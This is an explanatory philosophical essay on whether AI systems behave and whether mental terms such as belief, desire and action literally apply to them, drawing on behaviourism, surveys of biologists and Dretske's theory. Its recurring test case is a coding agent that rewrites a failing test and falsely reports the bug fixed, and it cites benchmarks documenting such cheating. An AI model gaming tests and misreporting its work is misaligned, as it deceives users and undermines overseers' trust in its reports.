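# Whether AI systems behave in psychology's sense, and whether mental terms apply to them

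## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

People describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems with words first used for humans and animals. They say that a chatbot "knows" the capital of France, that a coding program "decides" to start again, or that a model "cheats" on a test. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether such statements are literally true of present machines. Some think at least a few are. Others accept them as shorthand, and still others reject them as a mistake about what kind of thing a machine is.

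Developers also write this way in technical documents. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, a report on one of the company's language models, covers the model's "sabotage capability" and "evaluation awareness" as well as its skill at software engineering. When used about people, "sabotage" refers to something done on purpose and "awareness" to a state of mind. Whether the words mean the same thing when used about a model is part of the dispute.

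### Three questions

A sentence such as "the model decided to cheat" raises three separate questions. Does the model behave at all, or do things merely happen in it? If it does behave, may an observer describe its behaviour in psychological terms such as "believes", "wants" or "decides"? Are those descriptions literally true?

The two questions can have different answers. Behaviour here means what a system does in response to its inner state and its surroundings, which leaves open whether only living organisms can have it. A seminar abstract from the University of Oslo gives an even looser everyday sense, in which behaviour is whatever something does, as when chemicals react or a computer starts behaving strangely after a visit to a website full of pop-up ads. Saying this about a laptop does not credit it with beliefs. So it is consistent to say that AI systems behave and to deny that they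 literally believe or want anything. A technician might go further and say that the laptop "thinks" the printer is offline, because talking this way helps her find the fault. This is an as-if attribution, a mental description that she uses for convenience without claiming that the laptop has the mental state.

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. An ascription can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

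Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009), in *Behavioural biologists do not agree on what constitutes behaviour*, proposed a definition that limits behaviour to the responses of "whole living organisms". On that definition no computer behaves, whatever goes on inside it. Yet someone could accept the definition and still think that some machine has beliefs. She would only be saying that the biologists' word does not cover what the machine does with its beliefs. Her position would be odd but consistent, so no definition of behaviour can settle by itself whether machines have minds.

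Much of the recent debate is about whether mental descriptions are literally true. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses "inflationism" for the view that at least some attributions of mentality to language models are "accurate or appropriate", and "deflationism" for the denial of that view. A description can be appropriate for some purpose without being accurate, as the technician's was. A note in the paper adds that such statements should be read literally unless somebody offers a more plausible reading. This is a claim about what speakers mean, and a statement meant literally can still be false.

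### Behaviourism and its successor

Psychologists argued over whether their science needs mental terms long before anyone raised the question about chatbots. "Behaviourism" refers to several positions in that argument, which differ in what they rule out.

Methodological behaviourism is the rule that psychology should study what organisms do and leave mental states alone, because mental states are private and a science needs evidence that other people can check. Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, traces the rule to the American psychologist John B. Watson, who set it out in 1913. It does not require anyone to deny that mental states exist. A researcher who records only an AI system's inputs and outputs follows much the same rule and needs no opinion about whether the system believes anything.

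Radical behaviourism, B. F. Skinner's position, explains behaviour by an animal's surroundings and its history of reinforcement. If food follows whenever a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on, the rat becomes more likely to press the lever the next time the light comes on. Skinner did not deny that rats and people have inner states, but he objected that "they are not relevant in a functional analysis", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*. He held that thinking is itself a kind of behaviour, so explaining an outward act by an inward one leaves the inward one unexplained. Critics replied that the design of the experiments still relied on the animals' wants. Experimenters typically kept their rats well below normal body weight, so they could take it for granted that the rats were hungry and wanted the food. Radical behaviourists also assumed that one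 general-purpose process accounts for all learning, with no inborn principles to guide it. Gallistel finds that idea still influential in connectionism, the study of learning in networks of simple connected units. Today's language models are networks of this kind.

Logical behaviourism, which philosophers associate above all with Gilbert Ryle, holds that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about what that person tends to do. "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that she will tend to drink water if someone offers it. If this were right, anything with the right tendencies, including a machine, would literally have beliefs, because having those tendencies is all that "belief" would mean.

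The attempt to translate mental terms into descriptions of behavioural tendencies failed, for a reason that bears directly on machines. What a belief makes people do depends on their other beliefs and desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Gene believes that it is going to rain but leaves the house without a coat or umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. He has the belief without the tendency that was supposed to be its meaning. Adding "if he wants to stay dry" to the translation doesn't solve the problem, because wanting is also a mental state, and the translation was meant to remove mental terms. Pain raises a similar problem, since a determined person can suppress every sign of agony and a good actor can produce the signs at will. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, makes a different objection. We ordinarily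 think that Brad behaves jealously because he feels jealous. If his jealousy just is his tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause the behaviour, since nothing causes itself.

Even if a machine can have beliefs, Gene's case shows that an observer can't identify them from a single output, because many combinations of belief and goal are compatible with it. To pick one combination, the observer has to vary the circumstances or look inside the machine.

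Functionalism, the view that succeeded behaviourism in philosophy, holds that a state is a belief or a pain because of the role it plays, which consists of its causes and effects, including other mental states. On this view, it does not matter what the state is made of, so a machine could in principle have beliefs or pains.

Intentionality, the property of being about something, also recurs throughout the dispute. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest thing to a synonym. Intentionality has only a distant connection with intending to do something. Beliefs, hopes and fears all have it, whether or not anyone acts on them. It is an unusual relation because the thing a mental state is about need not exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed, but Cleopatra could not kiss Caesar unless he existed. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano thought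 that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. Words, pictures and signposts look like exceptions, because a signpost to Oxford is about Oxford but has no mind. The usual answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that their intentionality is derived from the minds that produce them. When a language model prints "Paris is in France", the sentence is about Paris, if only because English speakers have given the words their use. The dispute is over whether anything inside the model is about Paris in its own right.

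A state is conscious, in the relevant sense, if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with toothache. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish consciousness from belief and desire, which they think can be understood in undemanding terms, and they advise much more caution in attributing consciousness to language models. Someone can therefore ask whether a system has beliefs or desires without first deciding whether it feels anything. Consciousness matters to that question only for those who think it is required, such as a philosopher who holds that nothing can want without feeling.

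### How language models and AI agents work

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Strawberry" may become "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues use this to explain why language models have trouble counting the r's in the word, since the network receives the pieces rather than the individual letters. The network uses the sequence of tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or more rounds.

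The weights are set by training. In the first stage, the network predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of existing text. If it gave the actual next token the probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training procedure repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The resulting system continues text plausibly. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since people write both.

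Further training changes the weights towards other targets. Developers typically train the network on sample conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. Then people or other models rate competing answers, and the training makes the highly rated kinds more probable. In programming tasks, the rating can come from automatic tests. The model writes code, software runs the tests on it, and a pass makes the token sequences that led to it more probable. Developers call this reinforcement learning, and it resembles Skinner's chamber. But the reward depends on the tests passing, so a sequence that makes them pass without fixing anything earns the same reward unless somebody notices.

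After further training, a language model still produces one token at a time, so the common remark that it "only predicts the next word" remains true of its output. But its probabilities no longer simply estimate how human writing would continue, because training has also adjusted them to favor responses that earn good ratings.

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that other software connects to tools and runs in a loop. The model's instructions list the available commands and how to write them. When the model's output contains a command, such as one to open a file or run a program, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The loop continues until the model outputs a final message instead of a command. Through this loop, the model can delete a file or send an email by producing text. The weights usually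 stay fixed throughout, but the record of commands and results changes each round, as do the network's computations on it. Anyone who refers to an agent's inner state therefore has to say which of these they mean.

### Four test cases

The same four cases can be used to test any proposed criterion for behaviour, belief or action. Action here means behaviour that is done for a reason or guided by the one who does it.

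A strong current sweeps a beetle away. The beetle is alive and it moves, but the water is moving it. Levitis and colleagues asked behavioural biologists whether this was behaviour, and the example got an approval rating of 4.6%.

In the same survey, 97% counted a spider building a web as behavior. The spider produces the movements itself, and they fit together over a long sequence. It is much less clear whether the spider has the finished web in mind as a goal, or has anything that would count as a reason for building it.

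A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, switches it off when the room is a degree warmer, and makes no change in between. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He called the ascription legitimate, "partly as a provocation", but granted that it is unnecessary because anyone can understand a thermostat without it.

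The remaining case is an AI agent instructed to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The agent opens the files and runs the tests. It then edits the failing test so that the test accepts the program's wrong answer, runs the tests again, and ends with a message that the bug is fixed.

The example is simplified, but researchers have documented its main element, cheating on tests, many times. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) consists of coding tasks altered so that only cheating can produce a pass. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents an environment in which they could easily edit the test files or write the expected answers straight into the code. It found explicit cases of cheating by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *The Verification Horizon*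 (2026) has a category for tampering with tests. In one of its examples, the agent writes that there is a restriction on modifying tests, then adds a new file to the test folder anyway.

These findings show that such outputs occur and are not rare under test conditions, and they do not depend on any view about minds. *ImpossibleBench* counts a model as "cheating" if it passes a test that cannot be passed honestly, and a model can meet that condition whether or not it intends anything. The agent's closing message is false, because the bug is still there, but calling it a lie in the ordinary sense would also require showing that something in the system represented the bug as unrepaired when the message was sent.

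## What scientists count as behaviour

Calling the coding agent's closing message a lie requires a claim about the agent's inner states. Scientists who study behaviour disagree about what counts as behaviour, even in animals, so asking them may not settle the seemingly easier question of whether the agent behaved at all. Levitis and colleagues searched textbooks, dictionaries and journals and found more than 25 definitions of behaviour that differ in what they cover. They also found over 100 sources that they thought should have defined behaviour but did not.

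### Movements, effects and attempts

Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the biological study of animal behaviour, defined behaviour in 1955 as "the total movements made by the intact animal". Levitis and colleagues checked this definition against 20 examples. It covers a spider building a web. On their reading, it also covers a beetle in a strong current and a frog that orbits the Sun along with the rest of the Earth, since both animals move. It doesn't cover a dog that salivates before a meal. The words "made by" seem to exclude the beetle, because the water makes its movement, but then most of the definition depends on those two words, which it does not explain.

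B. F. Skinner, the radical behaviourist, grouped responses by their effects. A rat can press a lever with its left paw, its right paw or its nose. The movements differ, but each closes the switch, so they belong to one operant, a class of responses defined by a shared effect. This method transfers easily to software because it doesn't matter which muscles, if any, produce the effect. If the effect is that a program's tests pass, then repairing the program and rewriting the tests belong to the same operant, although the person who asked for the repair would see them as opposites. To separate them, an observer has to pick a different effect, such as the program giving the right answer.

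Not everyone in Skinner's tradition would say that software behaves. Lanovaz (2022), in *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, holds that the word "behavior" alone "implicitly applies to living organisms". He proposes a separate term, "machine behavior", for "any observable change in the environment produced by a machine". Yet he describes both in the same vocabulary. In his example, a robot says "hello" whenever it detects a human or a rat. Only humans respond, and eventually the robot greets only them. Lanovaz calls the human's reply a reinforcer and the human's presence a discriminative stimulus, a signal that the response will be reinforced. He defends the shared terms by arguing that they describe how surroundings affect responses without specifying the inner mechanism. If so, the separate name mainly indicates whether a researcher is studying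 a machine or an organism.

Some psychologists don't count every response as behaviour. *What is behaviour?* (Uher, 2016) discusses the clinical psychologist Bergner's definition of behaviour as "an attempt of the individual to bring about some state of affairs". Bergner analyses each behaviour partly by what the individual wants and knows, so mental arithmetic counts as behaviour but the knee-jerk reflex doesn't. Anyone who accepts this definition cannot first establish that the coding agent behaves and then ask whether it wants anything, because wanting is already part of behaving. Uher objects that such definitions build the explanation of behaviour into the behaviour itself, so the want can no longer be a cause of the behaviour it was meant to explain.

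In Uher's own definition, something a living organism does is behaviour only if it is external to the body, takes place in the present moment and is "functionally mediated" by something else external. The first condition rules out thoughts and most bodily processes, and the second rules out growth. Her example of a bird illustrates the third. A bird constantly gives off heat as it regulates its temperature, and this is not behaviour. But when it sits on its eggs and gives off extra heat towards them, it is behaving, even if it keeps still, because the heat now has a function that depends on something in its surroundings. By "function" Uher means a regular relation between events over time, which implies neither purpose nor intention, so her definition does not require the organism to want anything.

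Nothing in that account of function excludes machines, but Uher excludes them separately by restricting her definition to living organisms. She does this to distinguish what psychologists, social scientists and biologists study from what others study as the behaviour "of fire, water, air, soil and artificial intelligence". The only property she names that artificial intelligence lacks is being alive.

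### Whether printed text counts

A language model's output is text, and it isn't obvious that text can be behaviour, even when a person produces it. Uher distinguishes two levels at which language conveys meaning. The first is the signs themselves, such as sounds, gestures or ink marks, which people always produce and use by behaving, for example by moving their vocal cords or pressing keys. The second is the content, which Uher counts as behaviour only if it has a function in the situation in which someone conveys it. "Please go and get some milk" qualifies when said to somebody who can go, but a teacher's remark that mammals produce milk does not, because its content has no function in the classroom at that moment.

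Uher concludes, awkwardly for her own discipline, that researchers who analyse the content of answers to personality questionnaires are not studying behaviour. In her view, ticking the boxes is behaviour, but what the answers report about the person's habits is not, because it usually has no function for a respondent sitting alone at a desk. The same reasoning would apply to a language model's answers, whose content would at most describe how the model behaves elsewhere.

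Writing also differs from speech in that it remains after the writer has finished. Uher calls written words "material signs" and separates them from the behaviour that produced them. On this view, a saved transcript of a chatbot conversation is a product or a record, and the candidate for behaviour is the token-by-token process that produced it. Lanovaz, however, counts the output on a screen as machine behaviour because it is an observable change in the surroundings. The two positions are closer than they look, because the appearance of words on a screen is also an event.

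The coding agent is a harder case because some of its text has immediate effects. When it outputs a command to overwrite the test file, the surrounding software runs the command. In this respect the command is more like the request for milk than the teacher's remark, except that a program acts on it and no person needs to read it. Uher's examples always involve someone who understands the words, and she holds that meanings exist only in the minds of the individuals who assign them. So even if she dropped the restriction to living organisms, she could accept that the agent changes files and still deny that it means anything by its commands.

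### What behavioural biologists say when asked

Levitis and colleagues also surveyed members of the Animal Behavior Society, the International Society for Applied Ethology and the much smaller Society for Plant Neurobiology. They analysed 174 responses, 124 of them from self-described professionals in the field. Respondents judged the 20 examples and then 13 general statements, such as "Behavior always involves movement". The researchers calculated each approval rating by scoring agreement as 1, "unsure" as a half and disagreement as 0, then taking the average. An approval rating of 40% can therefore mean that fewer than 40% of respondents agreed.

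The beetle got the lowest rating of any example, 4.6%, and geese flying in V formation got the highest, 99.1%. No item got the same answer from everyone. Only 7.6% agreed with the movement statement, while 80% counted as behaviour a person's decision to do nothing tomorrow if it rains, although nobody could see the decision happen. The published definitions are far from what biologists think about the beetle. By the researchers' own scoring, five of the eight definitions they compared in detail count it as behaviour.

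Respondents disagreed about whether organisms other than animals behave. Overall, 36% agreed that only animals do, compared with 54% of professionals in applied ethology, who work with animals, and 14% of the plant society's members. Among all respondents, 48% counted plants bending their leaves towards light as behaviour, and 38% counted plants closing their stomata, the pores they breathe through. Among the plant society's members, the figures were 79% and 71%. That group had only 14 people, so its exact figures mean little, but the differences are what one would expect if scientists define behaviour to fit the organisms they study.

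More than half of respondents (52%) also contradicted themselves at least once, by accepting both an example and a general statement that rules it out. The rate among professionals was almost the same, at 51%. Of the 24 people who agreed that behaviour always requires muscles, 18 also accepted that a sponge, which has no muscles, is behaving when it pumps water. Twenty-three people said that only animals behave but also counted algae swimming towards food, though algae are not animals. Levitis and colleagues concluded that biologists rely on an intuitive sense of the word rather than a definition.

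The researchers proposed defining behaviour as "the internally coordinated responses (actions or inactions) of whole living organisms" to stimuli inside or outside them, except for responses that are easier to understand as development. "Organisms" includes groups, so the geese qualify. Inaction counts if the organism coordinates it, as when a guard dog recognises its owner and holds back its bark. Information processing alone does not count. The researchers knew that this excludes the decision about tomorrow's rain, which most of their respondents had accepted, but they thought it illogical to include thinking while leaving out other internal processing, such as hormonal feedback. By the same rule, a language model's computations on a prompt would not be behaviour, and only its output would be a candidate.

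### Asking other disciplines, and asking about computers

All 20 of those examples were about living things, so the survey could not show whether biologists would apply the word to machines. Calhoun and El Hady (2023) asked about machines directly in *Everyone knows what behavior is but they just don't agree on it*. Their survey reached neuroscientists, psychologists, ecologists, engineers, philosophers and others, and they analysed the 455 completed responses. On 43 of the 48 questions, fewer than 80% of respondents gave the same answer.

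"Can computer programs behave?" was among the five most disputed questions. The researchers ranked disagreement by entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread over the three options, yes, no and maybe. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the options, where *p* is the share of respondents who chose each one. It is zero when everyone agrees and highest when a third of the respondents choose each answer. A high rank therefore shows that academics were split, but not whether more of them answered yes or no. A "yes" is also hard to interpret because, as Calhoun and El Hady point out, some respondents may have meant only that it is sometimes useful to treat a computer's output as behaviour, which would be an as-if attribution.

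They looked for groups of people who answered alike and found seven, which they call archetypes:

- Broad: almost anything on the list counts. This group said yes to 94% of the questions about reflexes, against 67% for all respondents.
- Broad but mostly motor: a wide range counts, with more weight on movement.
- Broad, animals only: a similarly wide range, restricted to animals.
- Motor outputs, animals only: what an animal does with its body.
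- Cognition: mental activity counts, together with animal behaviour that is easy to describe in human terms. Only 19% of this group's answers about reflexes were yes.
- Well-defined behaviours: things animals do that scientists already understand well.
- Animals acting with intentions: most reflexes are out, with 25% yes.

People from the humanities were much less likely than others to be in the first group and much more likely to be in the last. Ecologists tended to be in the mostly motor group or the broad animals-only group. Professors were more likely than people at other career stages to restrict behaviour to the motor outputs of animals. When the researchers compared people by the organism they work with, those who use computer models instead of animals gave the most distinctive answers. But respondents broadly agreed that behaviour need not be intentional. If that is right, Bergner's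 definition is too strict, and someone can say that the coding agent behaves without saying that it intends anything.

Calhoun and El Hady acknowledge that their method of grouping could have produced more or fewer than seven archetypes. The amount of disagreement they found is also partly a result of how they chose the questions. They tested drafts on colleagues who study animal behaviour and made sure that no question got the same answer from all of them. The survey therefore does not show that academics disagree about most of the things they call behaviour.

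The two surveys tested different kinds of consistency, so their findings can both be correct even though they seem to conflict. Levitis and colleagues found that half of their respondents contradicted themselves, whereas Calhoun and El Hady describe individuals as largely self-consistent. Calhoun and El Hady trained a statistical model to predict a person's answers in one half of the survey from their answers in the other half. The model was right 63% of the time on average, which was better than chance. That shows a pattern in people's answers, but a pattern can include a contradiction. If most people who say that behaviour requires muscles also say that sponges behave, the model will learn to predict the second answer from the first, even though the two answers cannot both be true. Academics have fairly stable intuitions about behaviour, but the general principles they state often don't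 match those intuitions.

Surveys like these show that scientists do not share a meaning of "behaviour" that the rest of us could defer to, so neither "science has shown that only organisms behave" nor its opposite is a good argument about AI systems. The evidence is limited even about usage, because neither sample was random. Calhoun and El Hady recruited through Twitter, mailing lists and colleagues, and more than half of those who started did not finish. Usage also varies by subject. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, a psychology paper about how people judge programs, refers to the code behind "the behavior of the robots" without qualifying the word.

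Facts about programs and spiders, not survey results, determine whether a program's output has enough in common with what a spider does for the same word to be useful for both. Levitis and colleagues did not treat their survey results as decisive either. Their definition excludes the decision about the rain, which 80% of respondents counted as behaviour, and includes the bending leaves, which 48% did.

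### Which clauses exclude machines

The table applies five definitions to the four test cases. The answers for the beetle and the spider under Tinbergen's definition and that of Levitis and colleagues follow the researchers' own scoring. The other answers are based on the wording of each definition.

| Definition | Beetle in a current | Spider building a web | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
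| Tinbergen: movements made by the intact animal | Yes, if read literally | Yes | No, not an animal | No, not an animal |
| Bergner: an attempt to bring about a state of affairs | No | Yes, if the spider is trying to build it | Only if it wants and knows things | Only if it wants and knows things |
| Levitis and colleagues: coordinated responses of whole living organisms | No | Yes | No, not alive | No, not alive |
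| Uher: external activity with a function in the present surroundings | No | Yes | No, not alive | No, not alive |
| Lanovaz: observable change produced by a machine | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes, but too predictable to be worth studying | Yes |

Three conditions for behaviour would exclude machines, and the weakest is that behaviour requires movement. This would rule out a program that edits files on a server, but also the silent guard dog and an octopus that changes colour while lying still. Almost no biologist in the survey accepted movement as a requirement.

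The condition that a *whole* organism must respond is more informative. Levitis and colleagues use it to separate behaviour from physiology. If processes in cells, tissues or organs are enough to explain a response, it is not behaviour, so an animal that walks into the shade on a hot day is behaving but one that merely sweats is not. They admit that the line is not always clear, and they could not decide whether a heart pounding after a nightmare counts as behaviour. Even leaving aside that it isn't alive, a simple thermostat probably fails this condition, because a single metal strip that bends as it warms can explain everything it does. Explaining why the coding agent's test file changed, however, requires mentioning the network, its instructions, the result of the last test run and the software that carried out the command. It is unclear which of these belong to the whole, because an agent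 has no boundary as plain as an animal's body usually is.

The remaining condition in Uher's definition is that whatever behaves must be a living organism. Suppose a hen warms one clutch of eggs and an electric incubator warms another. Both give off heat, and the heat regularly keeps embryos alive. By Uher's definition the hen is behaving and the incubator is not, and only this condition separates them. The condition does not help anyone predict what either will do next or explain why the eggs stay warm.

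The "living" clause does not simply separate what evolved from what people made, which counts against reading it as short for something that does explain, such as a history of natural selection. Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, discuss "biobots", new living things that bioengineers construct, and credit them with functional behaviour. Biobots satisfy the clause although their design did not come from natural selection. One of the textbook definitions that Levitis and colleagues collected does mention selection, but they use that mention as an example of what a definition should leave out, since it does not help anyone decide what is behaviour.

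Levitis and colleagues also require that a definition not exclude something merely because it occurs outside the definers' own field. They apply this requirement to definitions that leave out plants. It also counts against the word "living" in their own definition, which excludes machines, unless there is some further reason for the word. Their stated reason is that the definition describes the subject matter of behavioural biology, which is a good reason for a biologist to leave computers out of a textbook. The University of Oslo abstract has a more ambitious aim: a definition that includes plants, fungi and bacteria but still distinguishes them from cars, computers and chemicals. The word "living" would include and exclude the right things, but it isn't an account of what the included organisms have in common.

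Organisms keep themselves going and die if they fail, so what they do can be good or bad for them, whereas warming eggs is neither good nor bad for an incubator. This may be the real difference between the hen and the incubator. Someone who thinks it is should put this condition into the definition in place of "living", so that we can check whether a particular machine meets it.

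## What makes an output something the system does

The beetle in the current moves, but hardly any biologists count the movement as its behaviour, because the water is moving it. Similarly, if a memory fault changes one character in a test file, something has happened to the computer, but if the coding agent outputs a command that changes the same character, the agent seems to have done something. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* quote the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who wrote in 1978 that the problem of action is to explain this contrast between what an agent does and "what merely happens to him".

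Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that a more basic problem is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers seldom discussed this because their examples were healthy adult humans, and nobody doubted that they could act. Someone can agree that the machine's memory fault differs from its trained output and still deny that either is an action.

Wong distinguishes sceptics from believers. Sceptics treat talk of AI doing things as a manner of speaking, like saying that volcanoes destroy villages or detergent cleans stains. Believers include Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose standard textbook defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and "perform actions". Wong objects that they never defend this premise, although AI researchers are much more careful about claiming that machines understand anything. But the sceptics' comparison with volcanoes isn't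 an argument either, unless they can say what a spider has that volcanoes and programs lack.

### Dretske on behaviour and its causes

The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave a detailed answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Lockery and Stich (1989) go through his argument in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. When a rat presses a lever, the main cause of its paw's movement is inside the rat, but when an experimenter lifts the paw, the main cause is outside. Dretske therefore uses "behaviour" for a process in which an internal state causes a movement. The movement is only the visible end of the process. This definition doesn't restrict behaviour to animals, and a summary of his views in *The Nature of Consciousness* counts plants and machines among the things that behave.

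Outside events still help cause what a system does. A light may come on just before the rat presses the lever, and the coding agent would have changed nothing if nobody had given it a task. Dretske distinguishes triggering causes, which start a process, from structuring causes, which explain why the system is set up so that this trigger has this effect. In an example from his *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

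Lockery and Stich imagine a thermostat that opens a friend's garage door on a warm day. The rising temperature triggers it, but a visitor would still want to know why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door, perhaps to let the dog out. Similarly, a failed test result may trigger the coding agent's edit, but to explain why the agent changes the test rather than the program, we have to ask how training shaped the network.

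Dretske wanted to show how reasons can explain what people do even though nerves and muscles account for every movement. Suppose Fred walks to the kitchen because he wants a beer and thinks there is one in the fridge. Nerve impulses trigger the movements of his legs. On Dretske's account, Fred's reasons help explain why he is structured so that those impulses produce the movements.

To explain how a reason could do this, Dretske starts with indication, which is little more than reliable correlation. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry region it also indicates rain. A state represents something only if it has the *function* of indicating it, and a state with that function can also misrepresent it. Tree rings have no such function, so they can't misrepresent rainfall the way the metal strip in a thermostat can misrepresent temperature.

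The strip has its function because an engineer connected it to the furnace, knowing that its curvature indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain why the heating comes on, but only through what the engineer knew and wanted. This is why Dretske doubts that a device wired by a designer acts for reasons of its own.

The rat's perception of the light comes to control its paw through learning rather than an engineer's design. At first, some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on but doesn't affect whether the rat presses the lever. As the rat gets food for pressing while the light is on, this state starts to cause pressing. Because the food depended on the light, the state would not have gained this control without indicating the light. Dretske calls the state a belief, or at least a primitive one. He also identifies the rat's desire for food with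 its tendency to form such connections when they lead to food, as Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) considers two answers. The first is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in high summer. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it can't persuade anyone who doubts that thermostats are different in kind. The better answer is that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. The engineer had to know what the strip indicates, but a developer can train a neural network without knowing which of its internal states indicates what.

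### Whether training a network counts as learning

Dretske was doubtful about machines, but his reasons changed. In his earlier paper *Machines and the Mental*, he claimed that people can respond to the meaning of symbols, whereas animals and machines respond only to the symbols. This would have excluded the rat too. Beckermann replies in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* that a symbol's meaning is not one of its causal properties, even when a person reads it. According to Butlin, Dretske argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because intelligence has to be a product of learning, and nothing artificial can be. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist networks.

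Butlin applies Dretske's conditions to AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, the network receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. A procedure called gradient descent then changes the weights slightly so that the correct category becomes more probable. After many pictures, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pandas and causes the output "panda". The pattern gained this effect because it correlated with pandas, just as the rat's brain state came to control the paw because it correlated with the light.

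AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin concludes that they are too weak, because a picture classifier pursues no goal. He proposes a further condition, that an agent must be able to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. AlexNet's label for one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and its training would not account for such an effect if it did.

Reinforcement learning does take account of later effects. Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. It estimates a value Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the algorithm computes an error:

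*R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state and *a*′ is the best action available there. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose opening a door earns no reward but leads to a room where the best action has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for opening the door is 4, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The algorithm therefore raises its estimate for opening the door. DQN then tends to open the door because of what comes afterwards, and Butlin counts such a system as an agent.

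A language model's first stage of training resembles AlexNet's in that the procedure supplies the actual next token and the training text stays the same whatever the network predicts. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks is closer to DQN's training. An agent's commands affect what it reads next, and opening a file can become more probable because it leads to passing the tests, although it earns no reward by itself. By Butlin's criterion, an agent trained this way can act. That doesn't establish whether a particular edit to a test came from this training. Earlier rewards may have strengthened such edits, or the network may have learned the pattern from human writing.

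I think training a network is more like a rat's learning than like an engineer wiring a circuit, because no engineer chose the connection that formed. As in the rat, it formed because of what an internal state indicated. The weights are fixed by the time someone uses the agent, but a trained rat's learning may also be over. There is still a difference, because the rat's brain contains the machinery that changes it, whereas a finished network usually does not, and separate software changes its weights. "The system learns" may therefore be true only of the network and its training software together.

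### Problems with explaining action by its history

Several of Ludwig's objections to Dretske apply to machines as much as to animals. In one, he asks us to imagine discovering that someone came into existence five minutes ago. We would still explain what this person does by citing his reasons, though he has no history of learning. An exact copy of a trained network raises the same problem. If the original acts for reasons, it would be odd to deny that the copy does too merely because nobody trained it. A defender of Dretske could reply, however, that the copy inherits the original's history.

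A more serious objection is that no belief has a fixed effect on what someone does, which is the point that defeated logical behaviourism. Dretske's account explains why an internal state causes the movement for which learning recruited it, but not why the same belief later causes something new. This difficulty is acute for the coding agent, because the same failed test can lead it to repair the code under one set of instructions and alter the test under another.

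Ludwig also argues that Dretske gets the order wrong. The rat's brain state acquires the function of indicating the light only when it comes to cause pressing, so the function can't explain how the state came to cause pressing. The earlier correlation explains that. A defender can say that mentioning the belief points us to the correlation, but Ludwig replies that we might then just as well mention only the correlation.

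Critics also complained that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how a reason contributes to a single act. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) tries to extend his account to single cases. For the coding agent, knowing why such networks tend to edit tests does not establish what happened in one particular run.

Lockery and Stich draw a more moderate conclusion. They think Dretske's account fits what was known about the neurobiology of conditioning and identifies a kind of representation useful in animal psychology, but they consider it a poor model of human thought. If they are right, a network that meets his conditions has something in common with a conditioned rat that a thermostat lacks, but it still has much less than people usually mean when they say that the agent knew what it was doing.

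### Millikan on what behaviour is for

In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* (2021), Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who also explains purposes by their history, gives the example of a mouse called Amos who runs away from a cat. He is also running towards a broom, the kitchen clock and London. All these descriptions are true, but only "running away from a cat" belongs in a study of behaviour. Regularity doesn't explain the difference, because heartbeats and knee jerks are also very regular.

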